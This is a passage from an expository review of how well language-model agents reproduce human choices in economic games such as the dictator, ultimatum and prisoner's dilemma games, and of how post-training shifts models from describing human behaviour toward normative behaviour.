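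A model can also score high on completeness because it is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) argue that a theory deserves little credit for approximating real behaviour if it could approximate most other patterns too, and they propose also measuring how well it fits arbitrary behaviour. They call a theory restrictive if it fits arbitrary behaviour poorly. This matters for language models because experimenters can steer them with personas, examples and extra training. GPT-4o matched the 11–20 data almost perfectly after being trained on them, but it could presumably have learned to match quite different data.

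Standard completeness scores a theory at the settings that fit the data best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a probabilistic version that scores a theory over a distribution of settings, so settings that fit badly lower the score. If we treat prompts as settings, an experimenter who tries 20 prompts and reports the result closest to human choices is reporting something like standard completeness. Someone who plans to use the model with a new prompt would learn more from the probabilistic version.

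### Choosing a measure

A charity that wants to replace a survey of donors with simulated ones might ask any of the following questions, each of which calls for a different measure:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much will 1,000 people give in total? | Mean gap |
| How many will give nothing, and how many will give each other amount? | Total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| How many dollars off is the simulated pattern of gifts? | Wasserstein distance |
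| Would a single gift from the agent look typical of a person? | Behavioural Turing test |
| Which of several appeals will raise the most? | Correlation with human rates across the appeals |
| How much more will people give if donations are public? | Ratio of treatment effects |
| What will this particular donor do? | Cohen's kappa for a single guess, log-likelihood for probabilities |
| Could a better agent predict more from the same information? | Completeness |

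## Matching human choices across several games

An agent that matches human choices in one game may not match them in another, because different motives can lead to the same choice under one set of rules and to different choices under another. Testing the agent in a second game can therefore reveal more about it than repeating the first many times.

### Two players who make the same offer

A formula from Fehr and Schmidt's *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation* (1999) shows how this happens. It describes a player who wants money but dislikes inequality. If the player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the player's utility is

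*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Alpha measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other player, and beta measures how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed beta lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than alpha, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that Fehr and Schmidt made this assumption for simplicity and believed some people have a negative beta, meaning they enjoy being ahead.

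Suppose a dictator has 10 dollars and gives away *g*, up to half. The dictator is then ahead by 10 − 2*g*, so

*U* = 10 − *g* − *β*(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*g*.

Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if beta is above 1/2. Giving half yields a utility of 5. A dictator with a beta of 0.6 gets only 4 from keeping everything and so gives 5 dollars, while one with a beta of 0.3 gets 7 from keeping everything and so gives nothing.

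In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse. A responder who accepts an offer of *x* below 5 dollars ends up behind by 10 − 2*x*, while refusing leaves both players with nothing and a utility of 0. Accepting is therefore better when

*x* > 10*α* / (1 + 2*α*).

A responder with an alpha of 0.5 accepts anything above $2.50, and one with an alpha of 2 accepts anything above $4. If both proposers expect the responder to refuse anything below $5, they offer $5, one because she dislikes being ahead and the other because he doesn't want to lose the money. An experimenter couldn't tell the two apart from these offers alone, but could from their choices in a dictator game.

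The two proposers would also make different offers to a more tolerant responder. If both expect the responder to accept $2.50, the one with a beta of 0.3 offers that amount, which gives a utility of 6 instead of the 5 from an even split. The one with a beta of 0.6 still offers half. A player's beliefs about the other player can matter as much as the player's own preferences. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the example of a completely selfish proposer with 40 cents to divide, who offers nothing to a responder he believes to be selfish and 10 cents to one he believes has an alpha of 0.5.

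The formula is too simple to describe everyone. Unless beta is exactly 1/2, it predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or exactly half, but about 40% of dictators in the six-country data gave some other amount. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) avoids this restriction by not using the version in which utility rises linearly with money.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* also estimates people's preferences from several games, then uses them to predict choices in dictator and ultimatum games that were not part of the estimation. In the experiment it uses, 136 people, mostly students at Tilburg University, each played six trust games, six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, and six small ultimatum games. In the small ultimatum games, the proposer chose between an equal split of 100 and an unequal one, ranging from 60–40 to 85–15, and a refusal left both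 players with 10. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone who accepts 30 but refuses 25 has an alpha between 0.3 and 0.5. Researchers could test an agent in the same way, by estimating its preferences in some games and checking whether they predict its choices in others.

### What it means to match people in several games

Researchers who say that an agent matches people across games may have any of these demands in mind:

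- *Matching the population in every game*: the agent's choices occur as often as people's do in each game taken separately.
- *Changing between games as people do*: when the rules change, the agent's choices move in the same direction and by the same amount.
- *Reproducing the links between one person's choices*: if the people who give most as dictators also return most as trustees, the simulated people do the same.

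An agent that matches human choices perfectly in every game also matches how the average choice changes between games, but an approximate match doesn't guarantee this. Suppose people give $3 on average in the dictator game and offer $4 in the ultimatum game. An agent that gives $3.50 in both is off by only 50 cents each time, but it doesn't respond to the other player's power to refuse. An agent that gives $5 and offers $6 is off by $2 each time, but it offers $1 more in the ultimatum game, as people do.

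An agent can match human choices perfectly in every game and still miss how people's choices in one game are linked to their choices in another. Suppose half the people in a population give 5 dollars as dictators and the rest give nothing, and the same half return money as trustees. An agent that decides each choice by a separate coin toss matches the human rate in both games. But it both gives and returns money in only a quarter of its runs, while half the people do both. A charity that used this agent to predict how past donors will respond to a new appeal would badly underestimate their response.

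Most tests of language models can't detect such links, because each choice comes from a separate conversation. To look for them, an experimenter has to give the same persona several games, or play the games one after another in one conversation. In a single conversation, though, the model may repeat its earlier answer.

### How one person's choices hang together

People's choices do show such links. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, collected decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others and when they played again later. Willingness to punish people for breaking a norm did not follow the same pattern. An agent whose every choice depended on a single trait of niceness would therefore show links between its choices that people lack.

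Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, looked for types of player. They set up tablets at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014, where more than 500 visitors played one-round games against random opponents. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, describe the design, which they later rebuilt for language models. Both players earned 10 points if they cooperated and 5 if they defected. When only one cooperated, the cooperator earned *S* (from 0 to 10) and the defector earned *T* (from 5 to 15). With 11 values for each, that makes 121 games, most of which belong to one of four families:

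- *Harmony game* (*S* above 5, *T* below 10): cooperating pays more whatever the other player does.
- *Snowdrift game* (*S* above 5, *T* above 10): it pays to do the opposite of the other player.
- *Stag hunt* (*S* below 5, *T* below 10): it pays to do the same as the other player.
- *Prisoner's dilemma* (*S* below 5, *T* above 10): defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

The researchers sorted the participants into five groups by how they played across the games:

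| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | *S* is at least *T*, so the other player can't get ahead |
| Pessimist | 21% | *S* is above 5, so the worst outcome is better |
| Optimist | 20% | *T* is below 10, so the best outcome is better |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | No consistent rule |

These types imply that a person's choices in different games are strongly linked. If everyone followed the rules exactly and the undefined players tossed coins, 23% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and 44% in a snowdrift game. About 20% would cooperate in both, made up of all the trustful players (17% of people) and a quarter of the undefined ones (3%). An agent that matched the two rates but made each choice independently would cooperate in both only 10% of the time.

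Real players follow the rules less closely. The researchers used a lenient test, accepting each rule because the average departure from it was too small to reject the rule statistically.

### Matching the population in 121 games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran the Barcelona games on three small open models of the 2024 generation: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model played each game 20 times without a persona. The researchers then compared its cooperation rates with people's and with those predicted by Nash equilibrium. The table shows the average squared difference between the rates, for which lower is closer, and their correlation:

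| | Average cooperation | Difference from people | Correlation with people | Difference from equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |

Llama's choices were the closest to people's, and Qwen's were the closest to Nash equilibrium. Llama also predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did. Its squared difference of 0.031 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game. Some of that error is due to chance, since 20 runs per game would produce a squared difference of up to 0.0125 even if Llama's underlying rates matched people's exactly.

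Mistral mostly cooperated when *T* was no more than 10, much like the optimists in Barcelona, so it resembles one type of person fairly well even though it fits the population poorly. Llama fits the population better, but only on averages. Cera Palatsi and colleagues deliberately avoided simulating individuals, so their results don't show whether Llama could reproduce the links between one person's choices.

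Llama needed a lot of preparation to match human choices. When the researchers simply asked it for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. They then let it reason at length, guided it step by step through comparing the payoffs, and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. The human pattern appeared fully only after this last step. To choose among versions of the guidance and the filter, they looked at games where *S* is at least *T* and kept the version that produced the most cooperation. This is a reasonable check on understanding, because any sensible player cooperates in those games. But people also cooperate most in those games, so the tuning favoured one of the main features of the human data.

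Cera Palatsi and colleagues also changed the instructions used in Barcelona, replacing lottery tickets with 10 euros per point and adding a statement that the difference between the players' points has no effect on the prize. They added the statement because models kept trying to beat the other player. Many people in Barcelona seem to have wanted to do the same, since envious players were the largest group.

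#### Predictions for untested games

The researchers then extended the ranges of *S* and *T* to 0–20, which added 320 games that people had not played. Llama continued to cooperate most when *S* was at least *T*, and cooperated less when *T* was above 10. Nash equilibrium predicts sharper boundaries in some places and mixed play in others.

The two sets of predictions differ clearly near the corner where *S* and *T* are both 0. There, two cooperators earn 10 each, two defectors earn 5 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. The equilibrium calculation, which starts with half the players cooperating, predicts that everyone will end up cooperating. Llama cooperated little or chose almost at random, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues suspect that it has trouble with payoffs close to zero. People probably wouldn't find this game so difficult.

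They preregistered the design of a human experiment that would decide between the predictions, but the paper reports no human results for the new games. Llama makes definite predictions for these games, but their accuracy can't be judged without human results.

#### A different set of prompts for each game

Another way to match a population is to vary the prompt. Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*. They studied seven roles in five games, using GPT-4o and the first-round choices of 68,779 people on the classroom platform MobLab. For each possible choice, GPT-4o wrote a description of a player who might make it, such as "a purely self-interested player". The researchers then prompted GPT-4o with the description. If GPT-4o made a different choice, they had the description revised, up to three times.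 An algorithm then selected and weighted the descriptions to reproduce the mix of human choices.

GPT-4o made only a narrow range of choices with its standard prompt, but covered the full human range in every game when given the descriptions. This is an advance on an agent that always gives half, but the algorithm fitted the weights to the same human data it was meant to reproduce, and each game needed its own descriptions. The result shows that GPT-4o can be steered to almost any choice, but not that one fixed group of simulated people would match real people in all the games.

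The descriptions also suggest that the games are linked differently for GPT-4o than for people. Xie and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions for different roles are, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Those for the trustor are closer to those for the bomb risk game (0.74) than to those for the dictator (0.62), so the descriptions GPT-4o needed as trustor were more about risk than generosity. But in the six-country data, dictator giving explained far more of what trustors sent than risk tolerance did. The comparison is loose, because similar wording is not the same as correlated choices, but it supports Xie and colleagues' own warning that the motives that steer a model may differ from those that move people.

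### Changing between two games

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested whether models respond to the other player's power to refuse an offer. Ten models played both games with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each was asked 3,000 times in total. The human data, which cover only the ultimatum game, come from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011) in villages in north-east India. Stakes in that experiment ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages.

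The table gives the average share of the money that each model passed on, over the four stakes that people also faced:

| Player | Gave as dictator | Offered in ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
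| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |

(The model names are the paper's own. Its list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 where the text has GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.5 where it has Opus 4.1.)

Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, as people generally do, and the other five offered less. Newer models matched the human pattern somewhat better, but Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, did not follow it, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. GPT-4 shows how testing a single game can mislead. Its ultimatum offers averaged 23%, close to the human 19%, but it gave away about twice as much in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

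No fixed alpha and beta can produce that pattern. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a proposer with a high beta offers half in both games, and one with a low beta offers at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Something else must explain the lower ultimatum offers, possibly the wording of the instructions. Andersen and colleagues wrote theirs to encourage low offers. The ultimatum version includes a long argument that a responder should accept any positive sum, while the dictator version has a shorter argument for giving little. Some models may have offered less in the ultimatum game because they followed the longer argument.

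Other small changes had large effects. Both prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request just before the final answer in the ultimatum game, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 21. Since most models were already more generous than the villagers, repeating the request generally moved their offers further from the villagers' offers. Telling the models that they already owned 493 rupees lowered the offers of all but one, whereas earlier earnings made no significant difference in the villages.

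The models matched people no better in how they responded to the stakes. People's offers fell from 24% of the money at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000, though only 24 people made offers at the highest stake. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step, but they started at 6% and soon dropped to almost nothing, so they were not close to people's at any stake.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

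*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 25 models, several of them from early 2026, from seven developers in 38 games ranging from prisoner's dilemmas to auctions. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds in advance.

The models differed much more in cooperation games than in coordination games, where players do best by anticipating each other. Their success rates in coordination games ranged from 62% to 85%, while their cooperation rates in cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An experimenter who tested models only in coordination games would therefore conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to Mengel's review.

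Cooperation also changed between generations, in opposite directions at different companies. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. We therefore can't assume that a model's successor will match human choices as closely as the model did, even when the name barely changes. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to each company's training, but studied only finished models and so couldn't isolate the cause.

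Average rates don't show how play changes over the rounds. In a game with a known end, people cooperate less as the rounds go on, typically only 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro depart from this pattern in opposite directions. Claude still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while Gemini cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine and then never in round ten.

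If we treat each model as one player, we can also use the study to see how choices in different games are related. Models that cooperated more also tended to trust more, similar to the pattern Peysakhovich and colleagues found in people. But cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining over a sum of money. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. We would need data from people who played the same games to know whether this is also true of humans.

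Some of the comparisons between models are weak because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its average depends heavily on its opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per combination, while the 16 others, mostly cheaper ones, also played one another. This may explain part of the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models (about 40%) and its larger ones (about 70%). It doesn't affect the drop within OpenAI's Mini models or the rise within Google's Flash models, because all of those models faced the same set of opponents. The paper also reports its trial counts inconsistently, with 54,560 for one part of the study and 51,906 for the whole.

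### Whose choices are the standard?

An agent's choices should be compared with those of the group whose behaviour the simulation is supposed to predict, because human groups differ. In the dictator game, the mostly student players on MobLab gave away 26%, while a six-country sample gave away 43%. An agent that gives away 35% is therefore too generous compared with the first group and too mean compared with the second. A study that reports a match with "humans" is incomplete unless it says which group it used.

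Students are the most common participants because they are easy to recruit. Xie and colleagues applied their method to groups from Engel's collection of dictator games. The descriptions that reproduced students' choices were mostly about maximising one's own gain, while those for non-students leaned more towards generous sharing. Online samples include non-students, but their members have signed up for studies and may have played the same games before. Visitors to a games festival are unusual in a different way.

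Culture matters at least as much. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), people everywhere seem to dislike having less than others, but they refuse unfair offers at considerably different rates across cultures. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, alpha is above zero everywhere but differs in size. Xie and colleagues found that choices in small-scale societies, such as the Hadza and the Tsimane, required more descriptions about fairness than choices in richer countries. An agent with one fixed style of play can match at most one of these populations.

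A model's choices should also be compared with those of people who played under the same conditions. The Indian villagers offered 19% on average, about half of the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across many ultimatum experiments. Large stakes explain some of this gap, but even at the smallest stake the villagers offered only 24%, after reading instructions that recommended low offers. A model that offers 40% after the same instructions doesn't match the villagers, even though it matches the average across ultimatum experiments.

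These differences are a particular problem for comparisons between games, because researchers often take each game's human figure from a different study. If we compare the 40% average for ultimatum offers with the 28% that Engel reports for dictators, people seem to give 12 percentage points more when the other player can refuse, but if we use the 43% from the six countries instead, they seem to give 3 points less. Neither figure measures how people respond to a change of rules. Measuring that requires choices in both games from the same people, or from groups drawn at random from the same population. Affonso's human figures come from separate reviews, so they are rough benchmarks for each game but not a standard for differences between games.

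### Recall of published games

If a model's training data includes the finding that people offer about 40% in the ultimatum game, the model could repeat the figure without understanding the game. Some models have clearly memorised the research. In two sample answers that Polachek and colleagues reprint, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning includes the claims that proposers usually offer 30% to 40% and that responders often refuse less than 20%. The model then offers 5 rupees out of 20. Yet its most common offer in the ultimatum game was 1 rupee, so a model that has memorised the research doesn't necessarily match human choices.

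Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons to think that Llama was not just remembering results. First, nobody had played the 320 new games, so there were no results to memorise. Second, the three models behaved very differently, although they had learned from similar text. The first point is correct, but it also means that there is no human behaviour in those games for Llama to match. The second is weaker, because models may differ in what they remember and in whether they act on it.

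The easiest check for memorisation is to change the wording. Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to repeat what they had memorised about familiar games instead of comparing the payoffs, so they wrote "other player" and randomly labelled the options A and B. Affonso used random pairs of letters. These changes remove the obvious cues, but a capable model can probably still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. New wording can also alter a model's choices for reasons unrelated to memory, as the repeated request to answer like a human did.

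Changing the payoffs is a stronger check, provided that the remembered answer and the reasoned one differ under the new payoffs. Suppose the experimenter triples whatever a dictator gives. A gift of $2.50 now leaves both players with $7.50. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving is worthwhile whenever beta is above 1/4. The player with a beta of 0.6 therefore reduces her gift from $5 to $2.50, and the player with a beta of 0.3 raises his from nothing to $2.50. An agent that has only learned that fair people give half will still give $5.

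A variant in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* works similarly without multiplication. The dictator has 30 cents and the recipient already has 10, so a gift of 10 cents makes them equal, while the familiar choice of giving half would be a gift of 15.

An agent can pass such a check and still be unlike people, since it may calculate the equal outcome correctly where people don't bother to. The altered game therefore also needs human players, and their choices must not have been available when the model was trained. This condition is hard to meet for older variants. For example, Cox's experiment used tripled gifts, and its average of $3.60 has been in print since 2004.

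## How training changes an agent's resemblance to people

A language model's resemblance to people can change between stages of training. A base model learns to predict text, much of which records what people said and did. Post-training then rewards the model for answers that people approve of. Since people often act in ways they wouldn't approve of, post-training could make a model a better assistant but a worse guide to human behaviour.

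Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. A normative account sets out how people should act, and a descriptive one how they do act. The base models were much better at predicting what people did in games with several rounds, but the post-trained models did better on simpler tasks.

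### Predicting a person's next decision

The main test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- *Bargaining*: two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects the other player's offers.
- *Persuasion*: a seller describes a product of uncertain quality in each of 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad. The person decides whether to buy.
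- *Negotiation*: a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals for a single item. The person can accept, reject or leave to trade with someone else at no profit.
- *Repeated two-option games*: the person plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player prefers a different option but both get nothing unless they choose the same one.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the game's history so far. They read off the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescaled them, as Aher and colleagues did. A model's score was the correlation between these probabilities and people's actual decisions. Within each pair, the model with the higher score won the comparison.

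They also compared the models on two tasks without repeated play: 2,416 two-option games and 1,001 choices between two lotteries. For these tasks, they scored each model by the correlation between its probability for each option and the share of people who chose that option.

| Task | Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
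| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | about 30 per choice | 28 | 62 |

In the four multi-round games, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The 120 pairs could have produced 480 comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on permitted answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Base models also won the majority under each of the many other thresholds they tried.

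The base models' advantage varied between games. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's median lead in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the repeated two-option games. The leads were smaller among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters (0.35, 0.22 and 0.04), so increasing model size doesn't seem to remove the difference.

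One family of models, Qwen, accounted for 97 of the 235 comparisons. Related models learn from similar data, so the comparisons aren't independent, and the published p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ exaggerates how certain the result is. But the result holds without Qwen, as base models won 131 of the 138 comparisons in the other families.

The score is a correlation, so the base models' higher scores show that they were better at predicting which offers a person would accept, but not whether they predicted the right number of acceptances.

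### Checks on the prompts

Base models normally continue plain text, while post-trained models use a chat format with marked turns. The main comparison gave each model its usual format, so the format could have caused the difference. But base models still won five times as often as post-trained ones when both models in a pair got the same plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. These ratios are lower than the 9.7 to 1 of the main comparison, so the format may affect the margin, but it doesn't explain why base models won more often.

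A post-trained model might also be answering as itself instead of predicting what a person would do. Shapira and colleagues checked this in bargaining and negotiation by telling the models to predict a human's decision. Base models beat post-trained models in 105 comparisons and lost 3. Results were similar when the models were told to be selfish, fair-minded, emotional, naive or expert. Across ten prompt wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

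Another four wordings produced too little usable data. Base models gave sensible probabilities only when the prompt ended in an unfinished line of structured data, with a gap where the decision should go. When the prompt ended in ordinary language, they gave most of their probability to words that weren't valid answers. Researchers who use base models to predict people's choices therefore have to take more care with the prompt.

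### Why the history of the game matters

The post-trained models' better results in one-shot games suggest that repetition gives base models their advantage, and the round-by-round results of the longer games also suggest this. In the first round, post-trained models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8.

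In the first round, the base models' advantage is missing, but the post-trained models have a clear advantage only in bargaining. Their leads in negotiation and persuasion are too small to mean much. If the two kinds of model were equally good, chance would produce leads at least that large more than a fifth of the time.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how people play one-shot and longer games. In one-shot games, people's choices are fairly close to the equilibrium that theory predicts (a correlation of 0.62). The post-trained models' predictions were closer to equilibrium than the base models' were (correlations of 0.41 and 0.28), which helps in these games. In longer games, people build reputations, return favours and retaliate, and a model whose predictions stay close to equilibrium will miss much of this.

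The base models' advantage may have a simpler explanation. Someone who has refused two offers may well refuse a third, and a base model, which has learned to continue patterns in text, could predict that without understanding why. The study's results don't show whether base models are better at following such patterns or at working out how people respond to an opponent. Shapira and colleagues leave open which features of longer games produce the advantage.

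### A possible mechanism

Post-training often uses a reward, a score that predicts how much people will approve of an answer. If developers trained only for reward, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model and maximise

average reward − β × (sum of *p* ln(*p*/*p₀*) over all answers),

where *p₀* is the base model's probability for an answer, *p* is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the beta in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.) The best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by an amount that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the total is 1:

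*p* = *p₀* × exp(reward/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *p₀* × exp(reward/β) over all answers.

Suppose that after a partner defects, a base model retaliates 60% of the time and forgives 40% of the time. Raters prefer forgiveness, so it has a reward of 1 and retaliation has 0. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is exp(0), or 1, for retaliation and exp(2), or about 7.39, for forgiveness. Multiplying gives 0.6 for retaliation and 2.96 for forgiveness. Dividing each by their sum, 3.56, raises the probability of forgiveness to 83%.

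Forgiving 83% of the time is the best compromise between reward and penalty. The reward is 0.83 and the penalty is 0.20, which leaves 0.63. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.40 and no penalty, while always forgiving gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.46, which leaves 0.54. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the model would forgive more than 99.9% of the time. If the base model's 60% was an accurate estimate of how often people retaliate, a researcher who used this post-trained model would see hardly any retaliation.

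Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training makes models worse at predicting people by reducing the probability of choices that raters dislike but people often make. Their results do show that post-training changes which behaviour a model predicts. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they would also have become worse at predicting choices in one-shot games and lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the formula. They didn't measure rewards or estimate β, and post-training usually also includes practice on example answers, which the formula doesn't cover. Researchers could test the formula directly by using the two models' probabilities for each answer to calculate its implied reward, then asking raters whether they prefer the answers with high implied rewards.

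The simplest version of the mechanism also can't easily explain such large falls in correlation. If forgiveness always earns the same reward, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by the same amount in every situation. A base probability of 20% becomes 65%, one of 40% becomes 83% and one of 60% becomes 92%. These probabilities are too high, but they are still in the right order, so their correlation with people's choices should fall only a little unless nearly all of them end up close to 100%. A large fall would require rewards that vary between situations in ways that don't match what people do.

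Shapira and colleagues also use "normative" both for what raters approve of and for what equilibrium theory predicts. These conflict in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect but raters presumably like cooperation. Training on approval should therefore move a model's predictions away from equilibrium in that game. The published correlations with equilibrium combine all 12 types of game, so they don't show whether this happened.

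### Limits of the comparison

All 120 pairs are open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers of closed models don't release the base versions. They range from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues see a consistent trend across these sizes, but whether it continues in the largest commercial models is unknown.

The people in the data were also playing against language models. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation they saw only a name such as Alice, and in the two-option games they knew that the other player might be artificial. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in a preregistered online experiment that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. Even people who suspected nothing were responding to a model's offers and messages, which may differ from a person's.

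The study also tests how well models predict people's choices. A base model could do this well from round to round and still not play like people over a whole game. Each prediction is based on what the person actually did in earlier rounds, but when the model plays, its own earlier choices become part of the history, and one unusual move can change the rest of the game.

### How post-trained models play repeated games

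The human decisions in Shapira and colleagues' two-option games come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), in which Akata, Schulz and colleagues also studied how five models play. These included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and newer models have long since replaced all five.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, players earned 8 points each in a round if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and the lone cooperator nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, but its partner defected. GPT-4 then defected in the other nine rounds, although its partner cooperated in all of them. GPT-4 earned 90 points in those nine rounds, when cooperating would have earned it 72, but its partner finished with 10 points instead of 82.

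GPT-4 remained as unforgiving under most changes to the game's wording, labels and story. It became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player might make mistakes, as earlier research had found people do. But it didn't play differently in the last round or when the chance of another round changed, whereas people often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again.

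GPT-4's unforgiving play is some evidence against the idea that post-training makes models behave in ways that raters approve of, since few raters would admire a player who never forgives. It doesn't refute the idea, because GPT-4's base version isn't available for comparison and might have been even less forgiving.

GPT-4 also failed to act on its own correct predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, people often take turns so that each gets their preferred option half the time. Against a partner that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even though it could predict the partner's next move correctly from the fifth round on. When Akata and colleagues had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to take turns. In games with 195 people, predicting first led to more coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and slightly more mutual cooperation in the prisoner's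 dilemma, and people more often thought they were playing against a human.

Newer evidence points to too much cooperation instead of too little. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with partners that changed. In the human data they used, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, which makes sense because a fixed partner can repay the favour later.

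The models didn't respond in this way. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma dropped only from 93% to 88% when partners changed, and Falcon stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%. That 50% is fairly close to the 56.1% that people reached with a fixed partner, so a single overall rate could make Phi look human.

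These results need some caution because each figure seems to rest on a single run of 100 rounds, and Gao and Raffo did no statistical tests. Their prompt also lists blue, the cooperative option, before yellow, so some of the apparent cooperation may be a habit of picking the first option. Akata and colleagues had excluded several small models, including a Falcon model with 7 billion parameters, because they picked the first option more than 95% of the time, whatever it was. Gao and Raffo also had no base versions to compare with, so their study can't show that post-training caused the cooperation.

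### Stronger reasoning and the theoretical solution

A model could also become less like people by reasoning better than they do. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) tested this in the ultimatum game with 100 coins. They compared four set-ups, which they ranked from weakest to strongest reasoning: GPT-3.5 with simple instructions, GPT-4 with the same instructions, GPT-4 with ten example choices, and GPT-4 with the examples and a reason for each. They ran each set-up at four or five levels of randomness in the model's answers, with 1,000 agents per role at each level.

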